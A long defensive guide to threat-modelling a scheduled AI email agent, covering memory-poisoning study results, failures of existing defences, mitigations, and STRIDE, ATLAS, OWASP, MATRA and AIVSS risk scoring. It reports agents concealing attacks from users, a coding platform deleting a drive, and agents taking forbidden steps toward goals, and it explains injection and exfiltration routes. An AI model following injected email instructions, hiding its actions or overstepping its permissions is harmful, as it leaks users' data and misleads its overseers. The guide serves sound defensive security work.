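For most models, running in the background made little difference to whether the agent saved the false memory. It mainly made the attack harder to notice, partly because a run that produced no message counted as hidden. The main exception was Sonnet 4.6, which saved fewer false memories in the foreground than in the background. MiniMax-M2.5 often revealed the attack in its long replies.

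The foreground figures may be a better guide to the 07:00 briefing. Although nobody is present at that hour, the run always produces a summary, which is also what the foreground test requested ("Check my emails and summarize anything"). The background figures fit the 30-minute check better because it is usually silent.

The effect was larger for a cruder attack, a plain instruction to save something silently, which succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast in 78.6% of background runs but only 10.7% of foreground runs. None of the hand-written attacks fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so the high rates for those two models apply only to an attacker who can develop something more sophisticated.

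The way the researchers chose their cases also raises the success rates. They started with 200 candidates, placed each false memory directly in OpenClaw's storage and kept the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. An arbitrary false memory would have less effect. Every test also began with the email already in the inbox, so spam filters could not have blocked it. Several of the models now have successors, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the study does not cover.

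Existing defences performed poorly. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 91.59% of the attacks. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore outside instructions, still saved the false memory in 49.07% of cases. AgentDoG, which audits the record of a run, missed 93.46% on OpenClaw and 40.38% on the Claude agent.

Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done worked better at exposing the attack. When the user's message included this request, the attack's rate of full success in the foreground fell from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. However, the OpenClaw agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the memory.

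*When Agents Remember Too Much*, by another research group, reports a similar weakness. Across five agent designs and four models, about 98% of its malicious messages entered memory, and about 60% later took effect. Agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, which makes the storage rate less surprising. In the paper's example, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. The agent remembers the new address and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker.

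### Mitigations for the morning run

The project manager can remove most of the morning run's permissions and still get a briefing. The table shows settings she could use and what she would lose with each.

| Mitigation | Setting for the 07:00 run | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate read-only credentials | A token that can read mail but not send, delete or change it | The agent can't answer an urgent client before she arrives |
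| No memory writes from untrusted content | Read access to the memory file, no write access to it or to scratch | The agent can't track a recurring issue by itself |
| Queue for approval | Proposed replies and notes wait for her | Every action waits until she has read it |
| Expiry date | The job and its token stop after 90 days unless she renews them | A missed renewal means no briefing |
| Run log | Code records messages opened, tool calls and attempted changes | Time spent reading it, and another store of private data |
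| Limits on frequency and duration | One run each weekday, with a limit of a few minutes | Mail that arrives at 07:05 waits for her or for the next briefing |

The morning job should have its own credential. If it shares her daytime token, she can't remove its right to send without also stopping her agent from sending during the day. A read-only token doesn't stop the job from sending data out by other routes, such as web requests, so she should remove those too.

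OpenClaw offers a stricter arrangement for mail that triggers a run on arrival. Its *Gmail PubSub triggers* describes a restricted reader agent for untrusted mail. Its plugin for other mail services also checks the sender and reads each message in an isolated session, though the sender check would again exclude new enquiries.

Blocking memory writes most directly addresses the findings of both studies, because a false claim that the agent can't save won't reach a later session through memory. The scheduled job must also run in an isolated session, or the claim could remain in the main conversation. If the memory file or standing orders are stored in the documents folder, the job's token should not allow changes to that folder.

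She can still keep useful notes. The run can list proposed notes in the briefing, each with its sender, and she can save the ones she wants during the day. This is slower, and she might still approve a plausible lie. If a note changes an address or bank account, she should confirm it with the person using contact details she already had. *When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes automating part of this work with a policy on what the agent may save and a check on memories when the agent retrieves them, and reports that these measures greatly reduce successful attacks with little loss of usefulness.

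An approval queue lets a scheduled run prepare work without completing it. Each approval should cover one exact action, as in the daytime. Old requests should expire, because a reply that made sense on Monday may be wrong by Thursday. The run should propose only replies the user has asked for in advance, so that the queue stays short enough to read.

Expiry dates limit how long a forgotten job or an unnecessary permission stays active, but they don't protect against an attack that happens before then. If her platform has no such setting, a calendar reminder to review the job is a weaker substitute.

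Code has to write the log, because a manipulated model can leave things out of its own account. Sonnet 4.5 kept the attack hidden in 25.0% of cases even when the user asked directly what it had done. The software could add a line to each briefing, such as "34 messages opened, 0 sent, 0 notes changed". She would notice an unexpected number without reading the full record each day. Changes to the schedule belong in a log too. OpenClaw records administrators' requests to manage jobs and whether each request succeeded.

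A scheduled run should not be able to create or edit jobs. Nous Research's Hermes agent disables its scheduling tools during scheduled runs to prevent endless loops. This also prevents a hostile email from causing the run to create another job. The project manager loses little, since she can still set up jobs herself during the day. She should also delete the 30-minute check unless she needs it, because it runs more often than the briefing and her restrictions on the briefing don't cover it.

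None of these settings stops a hostile email from distorting the briefing itself. The software can list the sender and subject of every overnight message below the summary, so she can spot an omission. This makes the briefing longer, and she will still have to open the messages that matter.

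## How are threats listed and ranked?

One hostile email could leak a contract, plant a false note or keep a deadline out of the briefing, and the project manager can't address every threat at once. She needs as complete a list of threats as possible and a way to rank them. Analysts have four common ways to build the list. The boundary where overnight mail enters the model's context is a good place to compare them because it is the most exposed boundary on her diagram.

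### STRIDE

Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of failure. An analyst takes each element of the diagram in turn and considers all six. At the mail boundary, this could produce the following list:

| Kind of failure | What it means | Example at the mail boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A stranger uses a client's name as the display name |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Hidden text puts a false date into the briefing |
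| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | The log doesn't show which email led the agent to send a reply |
| Information disclosure | Revealing private data | An email makes the agent forward a contract |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Hundreds of long messages use up the run's time limit, so no briefing arrives |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | A stranger who can only write to her gains the use of her agent's right to send |

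An analyst who thought only about stolen data would probably overlook the missing briefing and the inadequate log. STRIDE is less helpful for identifying causes. The false date, the leaked contract and the borrowed right to send all happen because the model follows instructions in text it should only have read, but none of the six categories identifies this cause. An analyst who didn't know about prompt injection could fill in the same table with threats such as forged senders and stolen passwords.

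OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, notes in *Agentic AI* (2025) that STRIDE and comparable methods were designed around traditional vulnerabilities, so analysts have to extend them to cover AI.

### MITRE ATLAS

The American research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS divides an attack into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (ways of achieving them). In the project manager example, an analyst could divide an attack into four tactics. An email gets hostile text into the context (initial access), the model follows it (execution), and the agent fetches the contract (collection) and sends it out (exfiltration). A false note in the memory file would count as a fifth tactic, persistence.

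Charting an attack shows the order of events, which the separate rows of a STRIDE table do not. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map reported OpenClaw incidents and identify mitigations. Sundar (2026) reports in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that charting the attacks also revealed chokepoints, techniques that attackers rely on. A mitigation at a chokepoint can disrupt many attacks.

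Because the analysis draws on reported incidents, it can miss attacks that nobody has noticed, and it also assumes an attacker. OpenClaw based its draft threat model on ATLAS and limits it to adversarial threats, so the draft doesn't cover an agent that misreads an honest email and cancels a supplier.

### OWASP's lists

OWASP lists 17 threats to agents. Three concern systems with several agents, so the project manager can set those aside. Of the rest, memory poisoning, tool misuse and goal manipulation clearly apply to her overnight mail. So does human manipulation, where an attacker exploits the user's trust in the agent. For example, her briefing might include a false notice that a supplier has a new bank account. An analyst using STRIDE could file this under tampering, but OWASP's entry makes it clearer that the target is the user.

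The entries overlap. OWASP describes agent hijacking under both tool misuse and goal manipulation, so one leaked contract could appear as two separate problems. The list also leaves general software threats, such as a stolen password, to other OWASP guides.

A threat's position on a general list is weak evidence of the risk it poses to a particular agent. OWASP (2025) also publishes a Top 10 for agentic applications, and gives EchoLeak as an example of "Agent Goal Hijack", the first entry in the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. But the document for OWASP's AIVSS scoring system has a separate list of ten core risks, described as being in descending order of severity, which starts with tool misuse and ends with goal manipulation. A single hostile email to the project manager could be an example of both tool misuse and goal manipulation.

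### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from a feared outcome and works back to the ways it could happen. The project manager could draw one for a leaked contract:

- A client's contract reaches a stranger. This requires both of the following:
  - The model follows hostile text, which could arrive in a message, an attachment or a shared document.
  - The data leaves, through the sending tool, a web request, an image in the briefing or a shared folder.

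The tree shows that her planned rule on outgoing mail would block only one of four ways the leak could happen. STRIDE would have identified the leak but not this gap in the rule. But a tree covers only an outcome that somebody thought to put at the top. She might never draw one for a missing briefing unless she had first found that threat using a STRIDE table.

Trees are therefore the best basis for ranking, and the other lists help to find missing outcomes and routes. Her asset table already supplies most of the outcomes.

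### How MATRA ranks threats

Van hamme and colleagues combine these approaches in MATRA, which they apply to a solo developer with an online booking platform. The developer instructs an OpenClaw agent through the chat application Telegram. The agent also answers customers' support emails, has full access to the database of customers, bookings and invoices, and runs commands on the developer's computer with the sandbox off.

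For each asset, they estimate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity (its correctness) or availability. This gives nine feared outcomes, eight of which they rate as high impact, so the ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood. They consider four sources of harm: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accident. The risk rating then takes four steps:

1. Rate each vector, which is a concrete route such as an instruction in a support email. The rating combines how well the attacker's skill matches the skill required with the chance that the route works despite existing controls.
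2. For each objective, take the highest likelihood among its vectors, because an attacker will choose the easiest route.
3. Across the objectives, take the lowest of these likelihoods, because all the objectives must succeed.
4. Count low, moderate and high as 1, 2 and 3, and multiply likelihood by impact.

The possible results are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. A score of 3 or 4 counts as moderate risk, 6 as high and 9 as very high.

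In the main example, a customer sends a support email whose attachment contains hidden instructions for the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out. The attacker has two objectives, manipulating the model and getting the data out.

| Configuration | Manipulating the model | Getting data out | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with no sandbox | High | High | High | 9 |
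| Sandbox without network access | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, recipient allowlist and output sanitisation | High | Low | High | 3 |

The sandbox blocks direct network connections from commands, but OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside it, so the agent can still email the records or put them in the address of an image that Telegram loads automatically. The easiest route determines the rating, so the sandbox doesn't lower it. The allowlist closes the email route, and sanitisation removes or rewrites web addresses that could carry data. Manipulation is still rated high because the agent is supposed to read customers' emails.

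The final risk score of 3 may be too low. The attacker is a customer, and an agent that answers support mail must be able to write to customers. An allowlist that includes them would let the attacker receive the stolen records in an ordinary reply. According to the appendix, the browser also runs outside the sandbox, and neither added control restricts which addresses it opens. If an attacker can send data out through the browser, the risk returns to 9 under MATRA's rule.

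The scales raise another doubt. MATRA combines the two parts of step 1 as follows:

| Match between attacker's skill and the vector | Low chance of success | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Van hamme and colleagues rate the malicious customer's capability as low, which is still a high match for a vector that requires little skill. Even if controls reduce the chance of success to low, the table gives a moderate likelihood and a total risk of 6. The published total of 3 is correct only if every remaining way out requires at least moderate skill. That is possible, but Van hamme and colleagues also describe the attack as needing no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message with embedded instructions.

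The same problem is clearer in another of their scenarios, where a moderately capable competitor uses a web page to make the agent run a database query large enough to stop the booking platform working. They report that limits on queries reduce this risk from 9 to 3. By their scales, the risk would fall to 3 only if every vector needed high skill, but writing such a large query is not especially hard.

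### Harm without an attacker

MATRA also covers accidents. In Van hamme and colleagues' example, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that bookings be unpaid. Customers who have paid receive cancellation notices, the payment system attempts refunds and the revenue report is wrong.

This tree has the same structure as the previous one, with a model error in place of manipulation. The agent must write a wrong command and have the authority to carry it out. Van hamme and colleagues rate the error as moderately likely and the authority as high. Combining the lower rating, moderate, with a high impact gives a risk of 6. A read-only database role reduces the authority to low and the risk to 3.

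Two details affect these numbers:

- **Likelihood.** For accidents, MATRA never rates a vector as more likely than the mistake itself. The table for attackers would have turned a moderate likelihood with no controls into high, and the risk into 9. This exception makes sense, because a missing safeguard doesn't make the model err more often.
- **Impact.** The paper's own assessment rates accidental damage to the database as moderate. The scenario uses high because MATRA takes the worst rating across all sources of harm. With the accident's own rating, the risk would fall from 4 to 2.

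The read-only role also prevents the agent from cancelling any bookings, so the agent can't carry out the developer's request. For tasks that must change data, Van hamme and colleagues suggest running the change provisionally and having a person confirm it.

OWASP's AIVSS document describes an agent that interprets a request to clear a cache as an order to delete the root directory, which holds everything on the disk. Such accidents also happen in practice. The document cites a December 2025 report by The Register that Google's coding platform had deleted an entire drive.

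An agent can also exceed its authority without making a simple error. OWASP's list includes misaligned behaviour, where an agent with no malicious input takes a harmful or forbidden step because it helps achieve the goal. If the project manager told her agent to collect every late timesheet, it might complain to a colleague's manager in her name. Testing the agent for factual mistakes would not show how likely this is. She can limit the harm as she would for an attack, by removing tools the task doesn't need.

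### The calendar-invitation ratings

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) rates threats to private users of Google's Gemini assistants. It demonstrates attacks that begin with an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation. For example, an instruction in an invitation's title could enter the assistant's context when the user asked about upcoming events. Some attacks leaked email subjects or started a video stream of the user, and one opened the windows of a flat.

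The method adapts a standard for cybersecurity in cars. A threat's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its impact scale suits a private person better than MATRA's business scale because it gives thresholds such as a loss of more than $10,000 and counts the theft of personal emails as critical. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and user interaction. A higher score means an easier attack.

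Most of the attacks needed only a laptop, a degree-level knowledge of computing, the victim's email address and less than a day of preparation. Under the paper's definitions, these requirements score an average of 2.5, which is "very likely". The researchers then rated the threats again, assuming mitigations that included isolating the assistant's components, checking inputs and outputs, and asking the user to confirm actions based on outside data.

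| Risk | Threats before mitigation | Threats after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 0 |
| Very high | 2 | 0 |
| High | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 4 |
| Very low | 0 | 4 |

Ten of the 14 threats were therefore high or worse at first. That is 71%, although the paper gives 73%.

Nassi and colleagues predicted the ratings after mitigation rather than testing them. They assume that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of work. That may overstate the difficulty, since contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues broke two other defences hundreds of times. Google deployed its own mitigations, which overlap with the proposed ones, and says it checked them by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. The ratings after mitigation don't measure Google's protections, so they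 don't show how much risk remains with those protections in place.

The new average is 7 divided by 6, or about 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any of the six scores would raise the average to 1.33, which counts as "moderately likely", and all six medium threats would become high.

The 07:00 run could add that point. Nassi and colleagues give the attacks 2 out of 3 for user interaction because the victim has to ask about mail or meetings. If the project manager connected her calendar, the scheduled run would read invitations without her asking, which scores 3. The higher score applies only to attacks that finish within the run. Several of the demonstrated attacks waited for the user to reply, which nobody would do during the 07:00 run.

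### The mitigation factor in AIVSS

AIVSS gives a weakness in an agent a score from 0 to 10. It starts with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, and adds an amount for what the agent can do. In version 0.8, OWASP calculates it as follows:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools and lasting memory, each of which scores 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. *M* is the mitigation factor:

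| Mitigation | *M* |
|---|---|
| Absent, weak or ineffective | 1.00 |
| Incomplete, not reliably enforceable or not tested under realistic attack | 0.83 |
| Effective, tested and consistently enforced | 0.67 |

The default is 1.00, so an assessor needs evidence before lowering the score.

In one of OWASP's examples, an employee plants false information in the database that a public relations agent uses for context. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8. With *F* at 7.5 and *T* at 0.97, the uplift is about 3.06, which raises the score to 8.9 without mitigation. A partial mitigation would reduce it to 7.4 and a strong one to 5.9.

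Even the best mitigation only multiplies the score by 0.67, removing a third of it, so a total of 6 or more can never reach the low band, which ends at 3.9. OWASP set this limit because agents behave in ways that testing cannot fully anticipate, and it calls the figure provisional. The limit is reasonable for a detector or a trained model, but too pessimistic for a restriction that makes an action impossible, such as a token that cannot send mail.

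An assessor also has to avoid counting a restriction twice. For example, read-only tools score 0 for tool access in *F*, and the same restriction could be counted again as a strong mitigation in *M*.

The scores may not separate threats very well either. In OWASP's first seven worked examples, CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4 become AIVSS scores from 8.9 to 10.0. The project manager still can't tell which threats to address first if almost all of them are rated critical.

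### Limits of the arithmetic

All these ratings depend on judgement. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this and use only three levels, recording a rating for every part of the tree so that others can challenge individual judgements. They suggest that test results could improve the likelihood ratings. But published attack success rates range from 0.5% to over 95%, so an assessor could use them to support almost any rating. For an agent that reads strangers' mail, it is safer to rate the likelihood of manipulation as high and concentrate on what a manipulated agent could do.

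The scores also look more exact than they are. They are ordinal, so they rank threats without measuring the distance between them. A MATRA score of 9 does not mean three times the danger of a 3. A 3 could describe a disaster that controls have made unlikely, or a trivial mistake that happens every morning. Those two threats need different responses, so the project manager should keep the likelihood and impact next to each score.

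OWASP tells assessors not to average AIVSS scores and to treat all scores within a severity band as equivalent, but its own formula adds and multiplies them. Two threats that score 8.3 and 8.4 are both in the high band. After the same partial mitigation, they score 6.9 and 7.0, so the first drops to medium while the second stays high.

MATRA's rule can also underestimate a threat that has several moderate routes. If an attacker has three independent ways to get data out, each with a 30% chance of working, at least one works about 66% of the time, but the rule gives the same rating as for a single route. The rule can also overestimate a threat that needs several steps. If an attacker must both manipulate the model and get data out, and each step has an independent 30% chance of working, both succeed 9% of the time, but the rule still gives the rating for 30%.

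Van hamme and colleagues recognise that the rule may underestimate risk when moderate paths interact, and they recommend looking at the whole attack surface as well as the easiest path. For a small threat model, writing the number of open routes beside each rating is enough.

### Ranking the project manager's threats

The table below applies MATRA's rule to the 07:00 run. As in the booking example, it rates manipulation by email as highly likely and an honest mistake as moderately likely. The last column assumes that she has removed sending, web requests and all writing from the run, and that the briefing is plain text.

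| Threat | Impact | Risk as the run stands | Risk with a read-only run |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the agent leak a contract | High | 9 | 3 |
| An email makes the agent alter documents that have earlier versions | Moderate | 6 | 2 |
| An email plants a false memory | Moderate | 6 | 2 |
| An email makes the briefing omit a deadline or state a falsehood | Moderate | 6 | 6 |
| The agent misreads an honest email and cancels a supplier | Moderate | 4 | 2 |

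The contract leak clearly ranks first now. If the run is read-only, its score falls to 3, the lowest a high-impact threat can have under MATRA, and the false briefing becomes the largest risk. So her next step would be to add the list of senders and subjects below the summary.

The ranking also depends on her work. If her company could lose a major client over a missed deadline, the false briefing would have a high impact and score 9 in both columns. Her daytime sessions need separate ratings because they would still have the tools removed from the morning run.

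## What should an entry say about the risk that remains?

A score of 3 or 9 helps the project manager decide which threat to work on first, but she needs the entry's text on residual risk to see how an attack could still succeed and what would make the score wrong. OpenClaw's entry on indirect prompt injection (T-EXEC-002) covers the kind of hostile mail she faces, and its maintainers rewrote it during 2026.

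### T-EXEC-002, field by field

The earlier wording below comes from OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), last updated on 4 February. "Frontier models" are the most capable models available.

| Field | February 2026 | Present wording |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS technique | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Unchanged |
| Description | An attacker puts malicious instructions in content that the agent fetches | Unchanged |
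| Attack vector | Malicious web addresses, poisoned emails, compromised webhooks | Unchanged |
| Affected components | The web-fetching tool, email ingestion, external data sources | Unchanged |
| Current mitigations | Tags around the content and a security notice | Tags with a random element, character normalisation, a security notice, and the robustness of frontier models |
| Residual risk | High, because the model may ignore the wrapper | Depends on the model tier; recommended models largely respect the wrapper, but an adaptive attacker can erode it |
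| Recommendations | Sanitise content; use separate execution contexts | Use separate execution contexts for wrapped content |

The technique number lets a reader look up the same attack in MITRE's catalogue. The vector field names email, so the entry clearly applies to the overnight mail, but it is less clear whether the entry covers a document that a colleague shares. The entry lists as components only places where hostile text comes in. It leaves out the sending tool, the documents folder and the memory file, where that text could do harm.

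OpenClaw's new residual-risk field is more useful than the old one in some ways. It ties the risk to the model behind the agent and describes the kind of attacker who could get past the wrapper, which OpenClaw calls "soft guidance". It also tells operators to set tool permissions and sandboxing according to how much damage they can accept. The project manager can act on this by choosing a stronger model and removing tools.

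However, the field no longer contains a rating. "Model-tier dependent" means the remaining risk varies by model tier, but the entry doesn't give the risk for any particular model or name the recommended ones. The risk matrix in OpenClaw's index still rates the threat as high, as it did in February. A reader can't tell whether the maintainers decided to keep that rating or forgot to update it.

The entry refers to the neighbouring entry T-EXEC-001 for evidence, which cites the arena's success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. T-EXEC-001 is about direct injection, while the competition tested indirect injection, so the figures are in the wrong entry. They also don't help someone whose agent runs on a different model.

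The entry has no owner, date or test. The February document had a date at the top, but the current index doesn't. Both are numbered "1.0-draft", so someone who wrote down only the version number couldn't tell which wording they had relied on. There is also no separate rating for scheduled runs.

The recommendations also differ. The entry recommends separate execution contexts to address this threat. The index's summary of recommendations omits these and lists checks on the agent's output, which the entry doesn't mention.

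These gaps matter because OpenClaw's maintainers, according to its security guide, usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a boundary such as a login, a tool policy or a sandbox. If an email made the project manager's agent forward a contract with a tool it was allowed to use, they would normally consider that a known risk of running the agent, not a bug. She should be able to learn about that risk beforehand from the residual-risk field.

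### Five things a usable statement contains

An entry should describe the full path an attack could still take. "The model may ignore the wrapper" identifies only a weakness. The project manager also needs to know that the model could then follow instructions in a stranger's email, open a contract and send it with a tool that has no limit on recipients, so that she can see where to block the attack.

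A risk rating holds only for certain settings, models and kinds of run, so an entry should list them. Apache Magpie (2026), a set of instructions and tools for AI agents that help maintain open-source software, lists conditions beside each of its security claims. For example, its developers promise that Magpie drafts email and never sends it, as long as the agent uses only Magpie's own mail tools. An entry should also say what happens when a safeguard fails. Magpie's developers record that one of its guards lets a command through if the guard crashes.

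**An entry should state the worst outcome and whether anyone can undo it.** According to the threat model of Ódinn, an agent platform in public beta, no such software can reverse a sent email, a purchase, a deletion or an arbitrary change on a remote service. Threats with the same score can differ in this respect. For example, someone can delete a false note from the agent's memory but can't undo the leak of a contract.

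**The evidence.** Without it, she can't tell a tested limit from a hopeful guess.

Models, tools and settings change, so an entry should say when somebody last checked the rating and what should prompt another check. Magpie's developers give such a trigger for each of the 11 residual risks they accept for their security tools. For example, they accept the risk of not pinning the certificates of the services Magpie contacts, but would reconsider if someone compromised a certificate authority that those services rely on.

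### Ratings before and after mitigation

OpenClaw also publishes a list of threats on its trust site. In May 2026 it rated memory poisoning through prompt injection as "Medium" without giving a reason. The rating could describe a serious threat that a strong mitigation has reduced, or a moderate one that nobody has addressed. In the first case the project manager should make sure the mitigation is switched on, and in the second she should look for one.

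AegisAgent's threat model is more informative. Kumar (2026), in *Threat Model (June 2026 reset)*, rates each threat's impact and likelihood before mitigation and gives a residual rating after it. A selection:

| Threat | Impact before | Likelihood before | Residual risk | Stated reason for the residual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email or web page triggers a privileged action | Critical | High | Low | None |
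| Harmless-looking text gets past a classifier | High | Medium | Medium | The rule can't catch content wrongly labelled as trusted at the source |
| Poisoned memory drives later actions | High | Medium | High | The control doesn't exist yet |
| The wrong person approves an action | Medium | Medium | Medium | It depends on the operator's own login and group settings |
| Someone forges a record of an approval | High | Medium | Medium | The default signing key is a file on the computer |

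The difference between the ratings shows how much the owner is relying on the mitigation. In the first row, a critical and likely threat becomes a low one almost entirely because of a single rule, so that rule is the first one to test. If the table showed only the final "Low", this threat would look like the least urgent of the five.

Kumar gives a reason for all six residual risk ratings above low, but for none of the 18 low ones. This is a weakness because low ratings also depend on conditions. For example, the low rating in the first row holds only if the software labels the email correctly, but readers learn this only from the second row.

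Giving the reason for a rating also helps when ratings seem inconsistent. OpenClaw's risk matrix rates both credential theft by a malicious skill and unauthorised command execution as medium likelihood and critical impact, but it calls the first a critical risk and the second a high one. There may be a good reason for the difference, but readers can't tell what it is from the labels.

### Where each defence stops

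*Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (Considus, 2026) offers another way to describe the remaining risk, by explaining how far each defence can be trusted. Considus makes Proton Bridge MCP, a program that lets an AI assistant read and send mail from a Proton account. The last column below combines limits that Considus states with some that follow from its description of the defences.

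| Defence | What it prevents | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The program labels text from attachments as untrusted | A cooperative assistant mistaking the text for a request | The assistant can ignore the label |
| The "organise" setting leaves out all five tools that send mail | Any sending through this program, whatever an email tells the assistant | The "full" setting includes them |
| The program refuses recipients whose address it has seen only in the body of a message or in an attachment | Forwarding invoices to an address written in a hostile email | Addresses from message headers are allowed |
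| The sender's address must be on a list that the user controls | Posing as the user's accountant | A harmful message can still go out under the user's own address |
| The assistant must mark a message as confirmed before it can go out | Accidental sending | A manipulated assistant can add the mark itself |

The program only checks a confirmation value that the assistant supplies, and the developer calls this confirmation "a speed bump and not a wall". That description is more useful than listing "user confirmation" as a mitigation, which could lead the project manager to assume that the code waits for her click.

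The recipient rule shows why even a good defence should be checked for limits. The program accepts any address that has appeared in a From, To, Cc or Reply-To field, on the assumption that it belongs to a real correspondent. A stranger who emails the user therefore becomes a permitted recipient and, like the customer in MATRA's booking example, could receive stolen data in an ordinary reply.

The maker wrote this account, so admitting some limits doesn't prove that the defences work. The project manager could test the recipient rule in a few minutes by sending herself an email containing an address that appears nowhere else in her mailbox, then asking the assistant to write to that address and seeing whether the program blocks the message.

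Magpie's developers similarly list 17 properties that they do *not* promise. For instance, they don't guarantee that the model will follow its written instructions, so an instruction never to do something isn't a control. Many of the listed properties have a note on a "false friend", a feature that a user might mistake for the missing protection. For the project manager's agent, a likely false friend is the notice around external content, which looks like a barrier on a diagram.

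### What supports a claim

An entry can refer to several kinds of evidence, and they support different things.

| Evidence | Example | What it supports | When to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test, which developers rerun after changes | AegisAgent's test that swaps in a different action after approval and expects a refusal | The tested case in the tested version | When the code changes |
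| Configuration check | An OpenClaw command that shows which sandbox mode is in effect | One setting on one installation | When someone changes the setting or installs an update |
| Cited study | The arena's success rates in T-EXEC-001 | How a named model handled particular attacks | When the model or the attacks change |
| Admitted assumption | "The provider keeps its customers' data apart" | Nothing yet, but it shows what somebody should find out | When someone confirms or disproves it |

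For each test it lists, an entry should give the date and result of the latest run. Kumar lists regression tests for each class of threat and the expected outcome of each test, but does not say when anyone last ran them or what happened, so a reader learns only what AegisAgent's developers intend to check.

Magpie's developers mark the source of every claim with one of four tags:

- *Documented* means that a maintainer wrote the claim in a named file of the project.
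- *Maintainer*, with a month, means that a member of the project's management committee confirmed it on the record.
- *Assumption* marks a cautious default that nobody has confirmed.
- *Inferred* means that somebody worked the claim out from the code, or from the absence of a feature.

The last two carry the number of an open question, and the project can't dismiss a reported security problem on the basis of an assumption or an inference. By November 2026 the maintainers had answered the questions behind all 36 of the properties they claim, so 27 now have the tag "documented" and 9 "maintainer".

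The developers also tested the new threat model on about 40 of the project's past issues, code changes and security alerts. Three of its draft claims would have led them to dismiss problems they had already fixed. One classed the project's development tools as unsupported, although the project had already repaired a flaw that let one of those tools follow links out of the sandbox. The developers narrowed all three claims. The project manager could do the same on a small scale by checking whether EchoLeak or the Superhuman leak would have counted as a risk under her entries.

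The tags record who stands behind a claim, not whether it is true. For example, Magpie's developers say that one way of installing Magpie stops if the version tag has moved to different code. This claim is tagged "documented", but the developers disclose in the conditions that, for the main framework, the agent performs the check by following written instructions and no code enforces it. A threat model that copied only the "documented" tag would make the check look more reliable than it is.

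### When documents and software disagree

OpenClaw's own pages give different answers to some basic questions:

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many threats are there? | 37, on the trust site in May 2026 | 22, in the documentation |
| What is the residual risk of T-EXEC-002? | High, on the trust site | "Model-tier dependent", in the entry |
| How long does a pairing code last? | 30 seconds, on the trust site | One hour for chat users and five minutes for devices, in the documentation |
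| Do tools run in a sandbox by default? | Yes, in the threat model's diagram | No, in the settings pages |

The trust site seems to have inherited its ratings from the old February draft. For all 22 threat numbers that the two lists share, the site gives the same rating as the draft's residual risk but leaves out the reason. The site's other 15 threats include memory poisoning and data destruction. The project manager cares about both, but neither has its own entry in the documentation. If she worked only from the documentation, she could finish her list without them and wrongly believe it was complete. The trust site lists both threats but gives no mitigations or reasons.

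The disagreement about the sandbox is more dangerous. The February diagram showed tools running in a Docker sandbox or on the host computer without saying which was the default, and the current diagram marks the sandbox as the default. But OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing*, in a copy from September 2026, gives the default mode as "off" and says the listed defaults are the real ones. The sandboxing guide gives the same default, and the documentation shipped with version 2026.6.9 describes the sandbox as optional, with tools running on the host when it is off. Someone probably confused two settings, since Docker is the default type of sandbox once a user turns sandboxing on.

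The difference changes how bad the worst outcome could be. With the standard Docker settings, a hijacked command would run in a separate workspace with no network connection. On the host, it could send out any file that the agent's account can read. T-EXEC-003, the entry on manipulated tool arguments, lists approvals as a current mitigation, but approvals are also off by default. Someone who trusted the diagram and that entry might let the agent run commands, mistakenly believing that both protections were active.

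The settings pages are a few months older than the latest copy of the diagram, so the default could have changed in between. The project manager can check her own installation by running `openclaw sandbox explain`, which reports the mode in effect. She should run it for the morning job's session too. The "non-main" mode sandboxes every session except the main one, so a scheduled job that shares the main conversation would run outside the sandbox.

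OpenClaw's security audit is a less direct check. It warns about some contradictions, such as Docker settings that have no effect because the sandbox is off. But OpenClaw presents the audit as a way to check whether an installation has drifted from its "conservative defaults". The sandbox is off by default, so a clean result doesn't show that one is running. If the installation differs from what a document describes, she should base her rating on the installation.

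### An entry for the morning run

Suppose the project manager has made the 07:00 run read-only and now writes the entry for the leaked contract. It could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | An email makes the 07:00 run send a client's contract to a stranger |
| Inherent risk | 9 (high likelihood, high impact) |
| Residual risk | 3 (low likelihood, high impact), for the 07:00 run only; daytime sessions have a separate entry |
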